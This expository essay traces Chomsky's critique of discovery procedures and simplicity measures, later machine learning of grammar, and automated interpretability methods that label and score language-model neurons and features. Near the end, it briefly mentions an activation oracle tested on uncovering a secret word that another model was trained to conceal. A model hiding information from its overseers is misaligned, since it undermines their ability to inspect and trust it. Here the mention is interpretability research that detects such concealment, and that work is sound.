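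Chomsky agrees that defining phonemes and morphemes in terms of each other could be circular, and shows how to avoid this. The linguist first defines separately what counts as a tentative set of phonemes and a tentative set of morphemes, then defines when a set of one kind is compatible with a set of the other. The phonemes and morphemes of the language are the compatible pair that, among other things, gives the simplest grammar overall. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together fix x at 6 and y at 4, without either number having to be known first.

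The past tense of *take* shows the advantage of this approach. A final *t* sound marks the past in *walked*, and a *d* sound marks it in *framed*, but no piece of *took* marks it. A linguist who thinks of morphemes as literally made of phonemes must still find such a piece or invent an awkward substitute. Chomsky instead represents *took* as *take* + past on the level of morphemes, just as *walked* is *walk* + past, and adds a rule that turns *take* + past into the sounds of *took*. Hockett had objected to a similar analysis in 1954 because he thought it would hide the resemblance between *take* and *took*. Chomsky answers that a linguist can write the rule to change only the vowel between *t* and *k* when the past morpheme follows, and can then extend it to *shake* and *shook* and to *forsake* and *forsook*.

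Linguists also had less reason to start their analysis with sounds than many of them believed. Bach suggests that sounds seemed closer to physical reality than sentences did. But Yuen-Ren Chao had argued in 1934 that linguists can analyse the sounds of one language into phonemes in more than one way. A linguist who starts from the phonemes has therefore already made choices that the sounds alone do not determine.

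Chomsky says that none of this rules out discovery procedures. A procedure could move back and forth between levels and revise its earlier results, and he cites parts of Harris's *Methods in Structural Linguistics* as examples of procedures that lead to interdependent levels. But he does undermine the insistence on a fixed order of work. Some linguists thought it too early to study sentences while problems about sounds remained unsolved. Chomsky thinks they confused the order in which linguists develop a theory with the order in which a procedure would have to find a grammar. He also admits that choosing compatible pairs by simplicity gives no method for finding them.

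### Whether anyone held the view

Chomsky's critics say that he attacked a position few linguists held, and some of the evidence is in his own *Syntactic Structures*. A footnote there lists works that aim at discovery procedures, by Bloch, Harris, Hockett, Rulon Wells and Chomsky himself (a 1953 article), but adds that such works often provide only an evaluation procedure. His example is Hockett's 1952 test for comparing two analyses. If he is right, several of his opponents were already doing what he recommended, although they described it differently.

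Bach had difficulty finding clear statements of the position, and he warned that some of Chomsky's followers had oversimplified it. He also observed that many linguists' research contradicted their stated principles. Chomsky knew that some structuralists had denied having any such ambition. According to Lin, he said in 1975 that they sometimes presented their procedures only as a way of organizing data, in which case no set of procedures was more correct than another. He still thought their work implied the stronger claim that the procedures revealed the true structure of a language.

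The stronger version is the one that spread. An article in *The New York Review of Books* told general readers that the aim of linguistic theory had been to give linguists rigorous methods for extracting phonemes, morphemes and larger units from a corpus. Historians have since questioned how sharply Chomsky broke with the structuralists. In *Chomskyan (R)evolutions* (Kibbee 2010), a collection of essays on the subject, John Joseph argues that intellectual revolutions are largely a matter of rhetoric and always leave some methods and people in place, but he still thinks it reasonable to call Chomsky's a revolution.

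This objection is stronger against one of Chomsky's arguments than against another. His doubts about a practical method for reaching a grammar hardly count against Harris, who let linguists guess and take short cuts. In the 1958 argument, however, Chomsky rejects the idea that a linguist justifies a grammar by showing that explicit steps *could* have produced it, however the linguist really found it. Harris seems to have held a view much like the one Chomsky rejects, since he wanted linguists to validate their results by explicit steps.

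### Measuring simplicity

Chomsky's alternative needs a way to judge which of two grammars is better. In *Syntactic Structures* he uses "simplicity" for whatever formal properties linguists decide to compare. He adds that only the simplicity of the whole grammar ultimately matters, because a change that simplifies one part may complicate another. A linguist has reason to be confident when simplifying one part also simplifies others.

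The best example in the book concerns the English word *do*. To make *They can come* negative, a speaker adds *n't* after *can*, and to make it a question, a speaker moves *can* to the front. *John comes* has no word like *can*, yet its negative is *John doesn't come*. Chomsky treats the *-s* of *comes* as a separate element that starts out before the verb:

John + s + come

Normally a rule attaches the *-s* to the verb that follows it, which gives *John comes*. Negation puts *n't* after the *-s* and so separates it from the verb:

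John + s + n't + come

Another rule then inserts *do* to carry the stranded ending, which gives *John doesn't come*. Forming a question moves the *-s* in front of *John*, where it is stranded again, and the same rule gives *Does John come?* The rule also accounts for the emphatic *John does come* and for *so do I*. Once the grammar can handle negation, it needs almost nothing new for the other three constructions. Chomsky takes this as a sign that the analysis is right.

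Chomsky does not define simplicity in the book, however. He says his results can only be suggestive until someone gives a rigorous account of it. He believes such an account is possible, and that most of his decisions would stand under any reasonable definition.

Counting symbols is not an adequate measure of simplicity by itself, because the count depends on the notation. One rule for *took*, *shook* and *forsook* is shorter than three separate rules only if the notation lets the linguist write the shared part once. The design of the notation therefore affects which grammar counts as simplest. By 1965 Chomsky accepted that there is no absolute sense of simplicity for linguists to borrow from elsewhere. Lin quotes him as saying that different measures will rank the same grammars differently, and that choosing a measure is an empirical matter.

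As Lin notes, this looks like the start of an infinite regress, because linguists who need a measure to choose between grammars may need another to choose between measures. Chomsky's answer is to require a measure that favours grammars with significant generalizations, but someone then has to decide which generalizations are significant. In 1957 he had proposed that linguists keep revising both their idea of simplicity and the permitted form of grammars until the grammars they select meet the external conditions, such as agreement with speakers' judgments. A linguist could abuse this by adjusting the measure to suit a favourite grammar. The main protection is that the theory is general, so a measure adjusted to suit English must also select acceptable grammars for other languages.

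### What became of the measure

The sixth chapter of *Syntactic Structures* is about linguists comparing theories. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, David Lightfoot points out that readers often think it is about children, though it never mentions them. Chomsky made the comparison between children and linguists prominent in 1965. A child, like a linguist, has a limited sample of a language, and many possible grammars fit it. Chomsky proposed that children are born with restrictions on what a human grammar can be, which he called universal grammar. He proposed that they also have an innate evaluation measure that selects the best of the grammars that remain.

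Lin traces how the restrictions gradually replaced the measure as the means of choosing a grammar. Chomsky thought it logically possible that the restrictions alone would leave just one grammar, but he could not see how this would work in detail. He therefore kept the measure, though he thought tightening the restrictions was more promising than refining the measure. In the theory he developed in the 1980s, all languages share a fixed set of principles and differ only in the values of a limited number of parameters. According to Lightfoot, one central parameter concerns how a verb connects to its tense marker, which differs between French and English. A child who only has to set parameters has little need to compare whole grammars for simplicity.

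In the 1990s Chomsky tried to derive those principles from more general ones, many of them principles of economy. Economy here is a proposed property of the language system, whereas the simplicity he wrote about in 1957 was a standard for linguists to use in comparing grammars. Linguists never completed the practical evaluation procedure that Chomsky had set as the field's goal, and most of his followers turned to searching for universal grammar instead.

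### Lin's defence of discovery procedures

Lin accepts much of Chomsky's reasoning. Lin agrees that if nobody knew the grammar of a language, it would be strange to expect a mechanical procedure to find it, and linguists would be right to propose grammars and compare them. But Lin thinks that speakers already consciously know the grammar of their language, though they do not know how they learned it. In Lin's view, Chomsky confused the grammar with how it is learned, and inferred from our ignorance of how children learn grammar that the grammar itself is hidden.

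One of Lin's examples is the question formed from *The man who is tall is in the room*. English speakers say *Is the man who is tall in the room?* rather than moving the first *is* to get *Is the man who tall is in the room?* Chomsky argued that children follow the correct rule without being taught it, and that the preference for such rules must therefore be innate. Lin answers that competent speakers simply know the rule, which is to move the *is* that follows the whole subject, however long the subject is.

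Lin instead wants linguists to look for the procedures by which children acquire grammar, starting from ideas like Harris's. The input is the speech a child hears, and the output should be the rules adult speakers know, so researchers can reject any procedure that gives the wrong rules. The earlier linguists had tried to find the procedures and the grammars at the same time, so they had nothing to check either against. Lin adds that Harris arrived at his rules by intuition and worked out their distributional basis afterwards.

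Chomsky did not rule out a discovery procedure. In the 1958 paper, he said that a general mechanical procedure for constructing grammars from raw data would be a major achievement and would reveal a great deal about how people learn language, though he thought linguists were very far from having one. More recently, Charles Yang suggested in *Toward a Discovery Procedure* that one may be close.

The weakest part of Lin's case is the claim that speakers know the rules consciously. Speakers can tell that *Is the man who tall is in the room?* is wrong, but they may not have been able to state the rule before a linguist did. Agreeing with a rule that someone else states is much easier. Linguists also disagree about the rules of well-studied languages, which would be odd if every speaker consciously knew them. If speakers reliably know only which sentences are acceptable and what they mean, a researcher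 can still test a discovery procedure against those judgments. But several grammars may fit all the judgments, and the researcher then needs a way to choose between them.

Lin's programme also does not assume that a procedure justifies its own output. The researcher starts with rules that speakers accept and tests whether the procedure can reproduce them. Lin expects that more than one set of procedures may pass, and suggests that researchers would then need an evaluation procedure to choose among them, with simplicity as one likely measure.

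## Attempts since 1957 to learn grammars by machine

Despite Chomsky's doubts about discovery procedures, researchers later wrote programs that recover parts of a grammar, mostly from material people had prepared by hand. Language models learn far more of a language, and from ordinary text, but their training produces a network rather than a written grammar.

### Word patterns in medical reports

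A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, often finds several possible structures and needs some knowledge of the subject to choose between them. In medical reports, for example, *The X-ray revealed a tumor* is normal and *The tumor revealed an X-ray* is nonsense. Grishman, Hirschman and Nhan (1986), in *Discovery Procedures for Sublanguage Selectional Patterns*, tried to collect such patterns automatically, so that linguists would not have to write them by hand for each new subject. They started from a proposal by Harris that in specialized texts, words with the same contexts form classes an expert would recognize. *X-ray*, *film* and *scan*, for example, all occur before *revealed a tumor* and form a class of medical tests.

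An earlier program by the same group had looked for the word classes as well. It did well with frequent words, but it put *chest* in the same class as *X-ray* and *film*, because doctors write *chest normal* when they mean the chest X-ray was normal. In the 1986 experiments, people assigned words to classes by hand, and the program only had to find which classes combine.

The corpus was eleven medical records with about 750 sentences. A parser with a hand-built English grammar analysed them, and people kept only the correct analyses, which left about 520 sentences. People also chose the right meaning for some ambiguous words, such as *discharge*, which can mean leaving hospital or a fluid. The program then reduced each sentence to its basic relations. From *patient continued to receive medication*, it extracted *receive*, *patient* and *medication*, replaced the words with their classes and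 added the result to a list. Human mistakes in the earlier steps put wrong patterns in the list, and someone had to remove them by hand. The researchers had expected the list to contain only patterns that a linguist had already found.

The parser chose among analyses using patterns that linguists had written earlier, even though the procedure was supposed to find those patterns itself. Grishman and colleagues accepted this shortcut because they wanted to know how complete the program's list would be, and people checked the analyses anyway. But no such patterns would exist for a new subject.

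The list was still growing after 500 sentences. The researchers assumed that the total number of patterns is finite and fitted a curve to the growth. For combinations of subject, verb and object, the curve levels off at 180 patterns. It reaches about three quarters of them at 520 sentences and 90% at about 900. Sorting words into classes reduces the gaps that Harris had expected in any corpus, but does not remove them.

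For the final test, the program collected patterns from nine of the records, and the parser used them on the 106 sentences of the other two:

| Source of the patterns | Correct analysis | Wrong analysis | No analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist | 54 | 25 | 27 |
| Program | 43 | 22 | 41 |
| Program, with one violation allowed | 53 | 26 | 27 |

The linguist had added patterns that seemed reasonable even if they were not in the records, whereas the program treated every missing pattern as forbidden. When the parser could ignore one violation per sentence, the program's patterns did about as well as the linguist's. The evidence for this improvement is 14 sentences, of which the parser got ten right, and Grishman and colleagues called their results encouraging but not conclusive. They concluded that a practical system would have to question an expert as well as read texts.

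### Measuring a grammar in bits

A program that chooses between grammars needs a numerical measure of how good they are. Chomsky had proposed simplicity but left it undefined. Minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, supplies a definition. The best grammar G for the data D is the one that minimises

L(G) + L(D|G)

where L(G) is the number of bits needed to state the grammar and L(D|G) is the number needed to state the data with the grammar's help. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 26 letters takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

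Suppose the data are the words *walk*, *walks*, *walked*, *jump*, *jumps* and *jumped*. One grammar lists all six. They have 30 letters, so at 4.7 bits per letter the list takes 141 bits, ignoring the marks that separate the words. Stating the data then means choosing one of the six entries six times, at log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits each, which takes 15.5 bits. A second grammar lists the stems *walk* and *jump* and the endings *-s*, *-ed* and nothing. These have 11 letters and take 51.7 bits. Each word now requires a choice between two stems (1 bit) and among three endings (1.58 bits), so stating the data takes 15.5 bits again.

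| Grammar | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six whole words | 141 | 15.5 | 156.5 |
| Two stems and three endings | 51.7 | 15.5 | 67.2 |

The second term matters when a grammar allows too much. A grammar that permits any string of letters takes almost no bits to state, but it doesn't shorten the description of the data, so spelling out the six words takes 141 bits.

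The measure also favours grammars that generate words outside the corpus. If *jumps* were missing from the data, the list would take about 129 bits in total and the stems and endings about 65. The grammar of stems and endings would still generate *jumps*.

The result still depends on the notation, as Chomsky's simplicity measure did. The totals in the example leave out the statement that any stem can take any ending, and they would change if the grammar were written another way. A fixed difference between two notations matters less as the data grow, but in a small corpus it can determine which grammar is chosen.

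John Goldsmith, a linguist at the University of Chicago, built a working program on this principle and described it in *Unsupervised Learning of the Morphology of a Natural Language* (2001). He applied it to texts in several European languages, from 5,000 to 500,000 words long. The program received only the text, with no dictionary or list of endings, and had to divide the words into stems and suffixes. Goldsmith checked 1,000 English words by hand and judged the analysis good for about 83% of them. The most common mistake was to divide a word that has no parts.

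The measure can compare two analyses, but it does not find them. If each word has at most one cut, there are four ways to treat *walk* (three places to cut, or none), five for *walks* and six for *walked*. The six words together have 14,400 possible analyses, and twelve words of the same lengths have over 200 million. Goldsmith therefore wrote heuristics to propose analyses. The program looks for word endings whose letters occur together unusually often and takes the top 100 as candidate suffixes. It then groups stems that take the same set of suffixes, as *walk* and *jump* do, and discards groups with only one stem. It uses further heuristics to generate changes, such as moving a letter from the stem to the suffix, and keeps a change only if it reduces the total number of bits.

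None of these heuristics justifies the result. Goldsmith could replace any of them with a better guess and evaluate the new analysis with the same measure. This is close to what Chomsky recommended, and Goldsmith compared the measure to the evaluation procedures of early generative grammar. According to *Computational Learning of Morphology* (2017), a review of two decades of such work, the successful programs have all weighed a model's complexity against its fit to the data in some way.

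But Goldsmith had decided in advance that words consist of stems and suffixes. His program could only cut words, so unlike Chomsky's rule, it could not connect *took* with *take*. It also learned nothing about how words form sentences.

### Yang's case for an adequate grammar

Charles Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks a discovery procedure is within reach if researchers stop looking for the best grammar. In *Discovery Procedure and the Scope of Linguistic Explanation* (2021), he suggested that the time for one had come. In a later talk, *Toward a Discovery Procedure*, he proposes looking for a merely adequate grammar and rejects theories in which a learner seeks the most probable, compact or accurate hypothesis, which would include those based on minimum description length.

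Yang's test of adequacy applies to one rule at a time. English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but many common verbs are exceptions, and a child has to decide whether the rule is safe to use on new verbs. Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N words is productive, meaning that learners extend it to new words, only if the number of exceptions e is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

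where ln is the natural logarithm. Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, derives the threshold from the time a speaker needs to find the right form. A speaker with a rule first goes through the exceptions, from the most frequent to the least, and applies the rule if the word is not among them. A speaker without a rule goes through a list of all the words. Yang assumes that the second most frequent word is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Finding a word in a list of 100 then takes 19.3 steps on average. With a rule and 10 exceptions, the average is about 9.3 steps, and with 40 exceptions it is about 27.7. The learner adopts the rule when it saves time, and N / ln N approximates the point where it stops doing so.

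In a corpus of five million words of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The threshold is 1,022 / 6.93, or about 147 exceptions, so the *-ed* rule is productive. The proportion of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls as vocabulary grows, from 40% of 10 words to about 14% of 1,000.

This helps explain why children make some mistakes and later stop. English speakers can say *assign them a task* but not *donate them a book*. Young children also say things like *I said them no*. Of the 40 most frequent verbs with the relevant kind of meaning, 30 allow the pattern and 10 do not. Ten exceptions is below the threshold of about 10.8, so a child who knows only these verbs should extend the pattern to all of them. Among the top 50 verbs, there are 16 exceptions, which is above the threshold of about 12.8. A child who has learned that many verbs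 should give up the general rule and remember which verbs allow the pattern, even if no one has corrected the mistake.

The threshold does not produce rules, so for years researchers had to propose each one themselves. Belth, Payne and colleagues, including Yang, automated this step for word endings in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021). Their program tries the most common ending in a set of words. If there are too many exceptions, it splits the set by a feature such as grammatical gender or the word's last sound, choosing whichever feature gives the most uniform group, and tries again on each part. On samples of English speech to children, it learned *-ing* and the plural *-s* from the first 50 words and *-ed* by around 500, matching the order in which children learn them. It also learned most German plural endings from 400 nouns, but found the rare *-s*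 in only about 20% of runs.

However, instead of a raw corpus, the researchers gave the program pairs such as *walk* and *walked*, with labels for tense or gender, and they had removed the vowel changes that many German plurals require. Yang also accepts that nobody has a complete account of which rules a learner can consider, and the method needs one to supply the rules whose exceptions it counts.

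Experiments with infants support the threshold. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, describe a study in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, some of which followed a rule about word order. The threshold for 16 sentences is 5.77 exceptions, and the infants learned the rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. The evidence from adults is mixed, because in some experiments how often they heard each word also influenced them, which should not matter under the principle.

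Friedman and colleagues then trained small language models on a similar rule, using invented words. The models often learned the rule despite more exceptions than the principle allows, and their accuracy did not drop significantly at the threshold in any of six tests. They also needed well over a thousand sentences, and repeating the same sentences helped. Even if the threshold describes children, then, it does not apply to every learner of rules.

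Chomsky's three procedures did not include a test of whether a grammar is good enough. Finding a grammar that passes such a test is easier than finding the best one, and it may be closer to what children do. But the test does not compare grammars, so when two different rules pass, another criterion is needed to choose between them.

### Language models as learners of grammar

A language model learns by predicting missing or following words in text, without labels showing which words are nouns. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of how well such models handle syntax. Many of the studies use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, and check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. On one widely used English set of these pairs,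 the best models equalled or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Models did best on agreement and less well where grammar depends on meaning, as in the use of words like *any*. They were also less accurate in languages with fewer digital resources. More than half of the results come from BERT, a model from 2018, and its variants, so these weaknesses may not apply to current models.

Training a language model is an explicit, mechanical procedure that starts from a corpus, as Harris wanted. It produces a long list of numerical weights, which the model uses to assign probabilities to sentences. The model predicts many of speakers' judgments, but its weights are not written as rules a linguist could read. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024) argues that language models can nevertheless help researchers develop discovery procedures in Chomsky's sense.

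Linguists disagree about whether this success matters for their theories. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentaries on one of their earlier articles. Some of their critics rely on an argument that goes back to *Syntactic Structures*, where Chomsky argued that a grammar cannot be a record of which words tend to follow which, because *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical although its words almost never occur together. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that language models are "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and trained on strings of words.

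Futrell and Mahowald answer that this objection confuses what a system learns from with what it can learn. Children also hear a stream of sound, not sentences already divided into phrases, and a grammar with phrases inside phrases can assign probabilities too. Their best evidence concerns questions like Chomsky's *Is the man who is tall in the room?* In 2018, researchers found that a type of neural network trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025, another group trained models on the same data with a more realistic task, and these models learned the rule based on structure.

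That result weakens the claim that only a learner born with a preference for such rules could acquire them. It does not show that children learn the rule in the same way, or how much the network's design contributed. Language models are usually trained on far more words than a child hears, though some researchers have trained small ones on about five million words, roughly what a six-year-old has heard. *Language Models as Models of Language* argues that such experiments, if the training text is carefully controlled, can test claims about what children could learn without innate grammatical knowledge.

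Other objections do not depend on the 1957 argument. Elliot Murphy and colleagues say that models fail to capture basic principles of linguistic structure. One of their tests asks whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical if *glart* can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure, and a newer model gave the answer Murphy's group had wanted. Philip Resnik objects, more seriously, that a model can match human behaviour while working completely differently. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the differences are important, but think that models can still suggest hypotheses about the brain.

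They also deny that language models replace linguistic theory, though some critics suspect them of wanting this. In their view, linguists' theories remain the best available descriptions of what speakers know. Researchers who study grammar inside a model have to use concepts from those theories or reinvent them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is more pessimistic about neural networks that recognize images. He argues that if simple rules could explain their decisions, people would have solved image recognition long ago. If the same is true of language, no grammar short enough to read would fully describe what a model has learned.

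Tests of a model's answers cannot show which rules it uses, because different internal rules can produce the same answers. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model and change what they find there. Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies used such interventions, and that the field still has limited insight into how models process syntax.

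## How a language model labels a neuron and scores the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the labels. GPT-2 XL is a much smaller language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, and the team published a label and a score for all 307,200 neurons.

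### The loop of 2023

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) later tried to improve OpenAI's method, and they describe the original in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. OpenAI's team ran 60,000 excerpts of GPT-2's training text through the model, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team kept the five excerpts with the highest activations.

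GPT-4, the explainer, then received the five excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, and returned a short label. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the fifth layer that GPT-4 labelled as responding to citations. One of the passages that activated it contained the reference "Testament of Moses 1:16–17".

GPT-4 also scored the label. In a separate prompt, it received the label and new excerpts without their activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, from 0 to 10. A good label should make these predictions accurate.

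The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. If a is the true activation on a token, s is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

where Σ means adding up over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly as the neuron does, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have an average of 2:

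| Token | True | Predicted | True − 2 | Predicted − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 60. The squares of the true differences add up to 48 and those of the predicted differences to 80, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The strongest activations dominate the score. Missing the weak activation on the last token lowered it by only about 0.03, but if the scorer had found only that activation and predicted 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the score would have been 0.

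Many neurons stay at zero on most text, leaving no activity there for the predictions to match. According to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team therefore also computed scores on a mixture of strongly activating and randomly chosen excerpts. It also tried a more direct test, replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much GPT-2's output changed. That test took a lot of computation, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations was a reasonable substitute.

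Most of the labels scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the published data, gives an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which means they account for most of the neuron's strongest activity. These labels make up about 0.3% of the total, and OpenAI said most of the neurons they describe were not very interesting.

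GPT-4's limitations explain only part of the low scores. Contractors also labeled some neurons, and their labels scored better than GPT-4's but still low. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short label will predict its activity well. The team also searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could label easily. The directions it found averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the loop can produce accurate predictions for some units, but because the search selected for high scores, it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those directions as units.

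Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, such as ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. When GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, wrote the labels, these prompts raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, level with GPT-4. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to GPT-4's scores. Human ratings were much more favorable than the automated scores. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's labels at around 4.4 out of 5 for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. In the team's own simulations, which used a cheaper scorer, labels for neurons of this kind averaged only about 0.22.

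### Four ways to score a label

Researchers now call the 2023 score "simulation" and often use it alongside three other scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines all four.

Detection asks the scorer about whole passages. The scorer reads the label and a set of passages, typically ten on which the feature is strongly active and ten random ones on which it is inactive, and says which of them fit the label. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, counting ties as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, this reduces to

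detection = (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected) / 2

A scorer that accepts eight of the ten active passages and rejects nine of the ten inactive ones gets (0.8 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.85, while guessing gets 0.5 on average.

Fuzzing applies the same formula to individual tokens. The scorer sees passages in which some tokens are marked, and it has to say whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature:

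fuzzing = (share of correct markings accepted + share of wrong markings rejected) / 2

A label can score differently on detection and fuzzing. For example, a feature might be active on the word *of* only in titles such as *Duke of York*. The label "the word *of*" would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in each title, but badly on detection, because *of* also occurs in many of the random passages.

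Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and it tests whether anything other than the labelled concept activates the feature. The scorer rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Researchers discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest from the highest activation to the lowest. If R passages express the concept, then

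purity = (1/R) × Σ (number of concept passages in the top k) / k

where the sum covers each rank k at which a concept passage stands. If there are five passages and the concept appears in the first, second and fourth, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. A feature that is strongly active on both tax law and birdsong would have low purity for the label "tax law", even if every passage about tax law activated it.

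These scores measure how well a label fits a sample of text, and they depend on the sample. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score can change greatly when researchers draw different passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the test data that could help a scorer that ignores the label.

Sometimes researchers know the correct description of a unit because they built the unit themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method in which one model summarizes the phrases that most activate a unit, writes new text to match the summary and checks whether that text also activates the unit. On artificial units that responded to known topics, SASC recovered the correct description 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when researchers restricted the text or added noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high, because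 the text contained examples written for those same topics.

### Labelling millions of features

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the loop to sparse autoencoder features. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a research group. Their software, Delphi, and OpenAI's original system dominate current practice, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

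Delphi first records feature activations on a sample of ten million tokens, mostly from the web. The explainer, Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed afterwards. One feature was active in passages that contained *return to*, *circle back*, *retreat* and *regression*. The explainer's label for it described prepositions and verbs expressing movement or change, often a return or reversal.

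Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a test that separates active passages from inactive ones. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict from a label is whether the feature is active at all. Traditional simulation concentrates on the active passages and is also more expensive. With Llama as the scorer, simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. In an earlier post, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with its system and about $200,000 with previous methods.

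Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with people about as well. People rated how well each of 81 labels matched its feature's activity in several passages, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Labels for sparse autoencoder features also scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, which supports the idea that many of the low scores in 2023 were due to the choice of neurons as the unit. Llama's labels scored about as well as labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, and labels from a person.

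A feature that is never active in the sample gets no label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one of Google's models, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens. When the researchers used text closer to what the autoencoder was trained on, only 1% were never active. Harris expected similar gaps in any corpus, but these are easier to measure because researchers start with a complete list of features.

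### Beyond the strongest examples

Bills and colleagues got their best scores by showing the explainer only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues got better scores by sampling from the whole range of activations. They tested more than 500 features on 100 active and 100 inactive passages each, taking equal numbers of active passages from ten levels of strength. Labels based on the strongest examples were short, specific and better at excluding inactive passages, but they often missed weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more cases, but some were too broad to be very informative.

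The advantage of sampling widely depends on how researchers score the labels. If they use only the strongest activations, they will not notice when a label fails on weaker ones. A feature's weak activations might also be noise, in which case a label that leaves them out better describes what the feature does.

An explainer can also run experiments. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 invented possible counterexamples to its label and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system for image models in which a language model repeatedly generates and edits pictures to see what activates a neuron. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose several competing labels for a feature and test them on prompts designed to distinguish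 them. They report that this produces better labels than the explainer writes in a single attempt.

### Labelling a feature by its effects

All these labels describe the text that activates a feature, but not what the feature then does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the same label would fit either function.

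*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two ways to label a feature by its effect on the output. In one, researchers strengthen the feature and see which tokens become more probable. In the other, they apply the network's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens, directly to the feature's direction. The explainer then writes a label from the resulting list of tokens.

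*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* found that output-based labels predicted a feature's effects better than input-based labels did, and that combining the two worked best on both kinds of test. The output-based labels also helped find text that activates features previously thought to be "dead", or never active.

Some features are hard to label except by their effect on a model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words connected with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, so a label based on input would have to describe all the situations in which people mention reputations. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, an analysis of Delphi's labels for 50 features, lists poor labels for such features as a recurring type of failure, because Delphi's labels are not based on which tokens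 a feature makes more probable. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) takes a similar output-based approach with models that process images.

### Models trained to describe activations

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activations directly, without example passages. They replace the list of numbers for one of the describing model's input tokens with activations from another model or a copy of the same model, and train it to describe what those activations contain.

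*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes the correct answers for training from an existing labelling procedure. The explainer receives a feature's direction and learns to give the same label as the procedure, and it then does well on directions outside its training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes the answers from the text behind the activations. The model learns, for example, to name the tokens that came before or after, or to answer questions about instructions given to the model that produced the activations. The researchers then tested it on harder tasks, such as finding a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

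An activation oracle produces an answer whether or not there is good evidence for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

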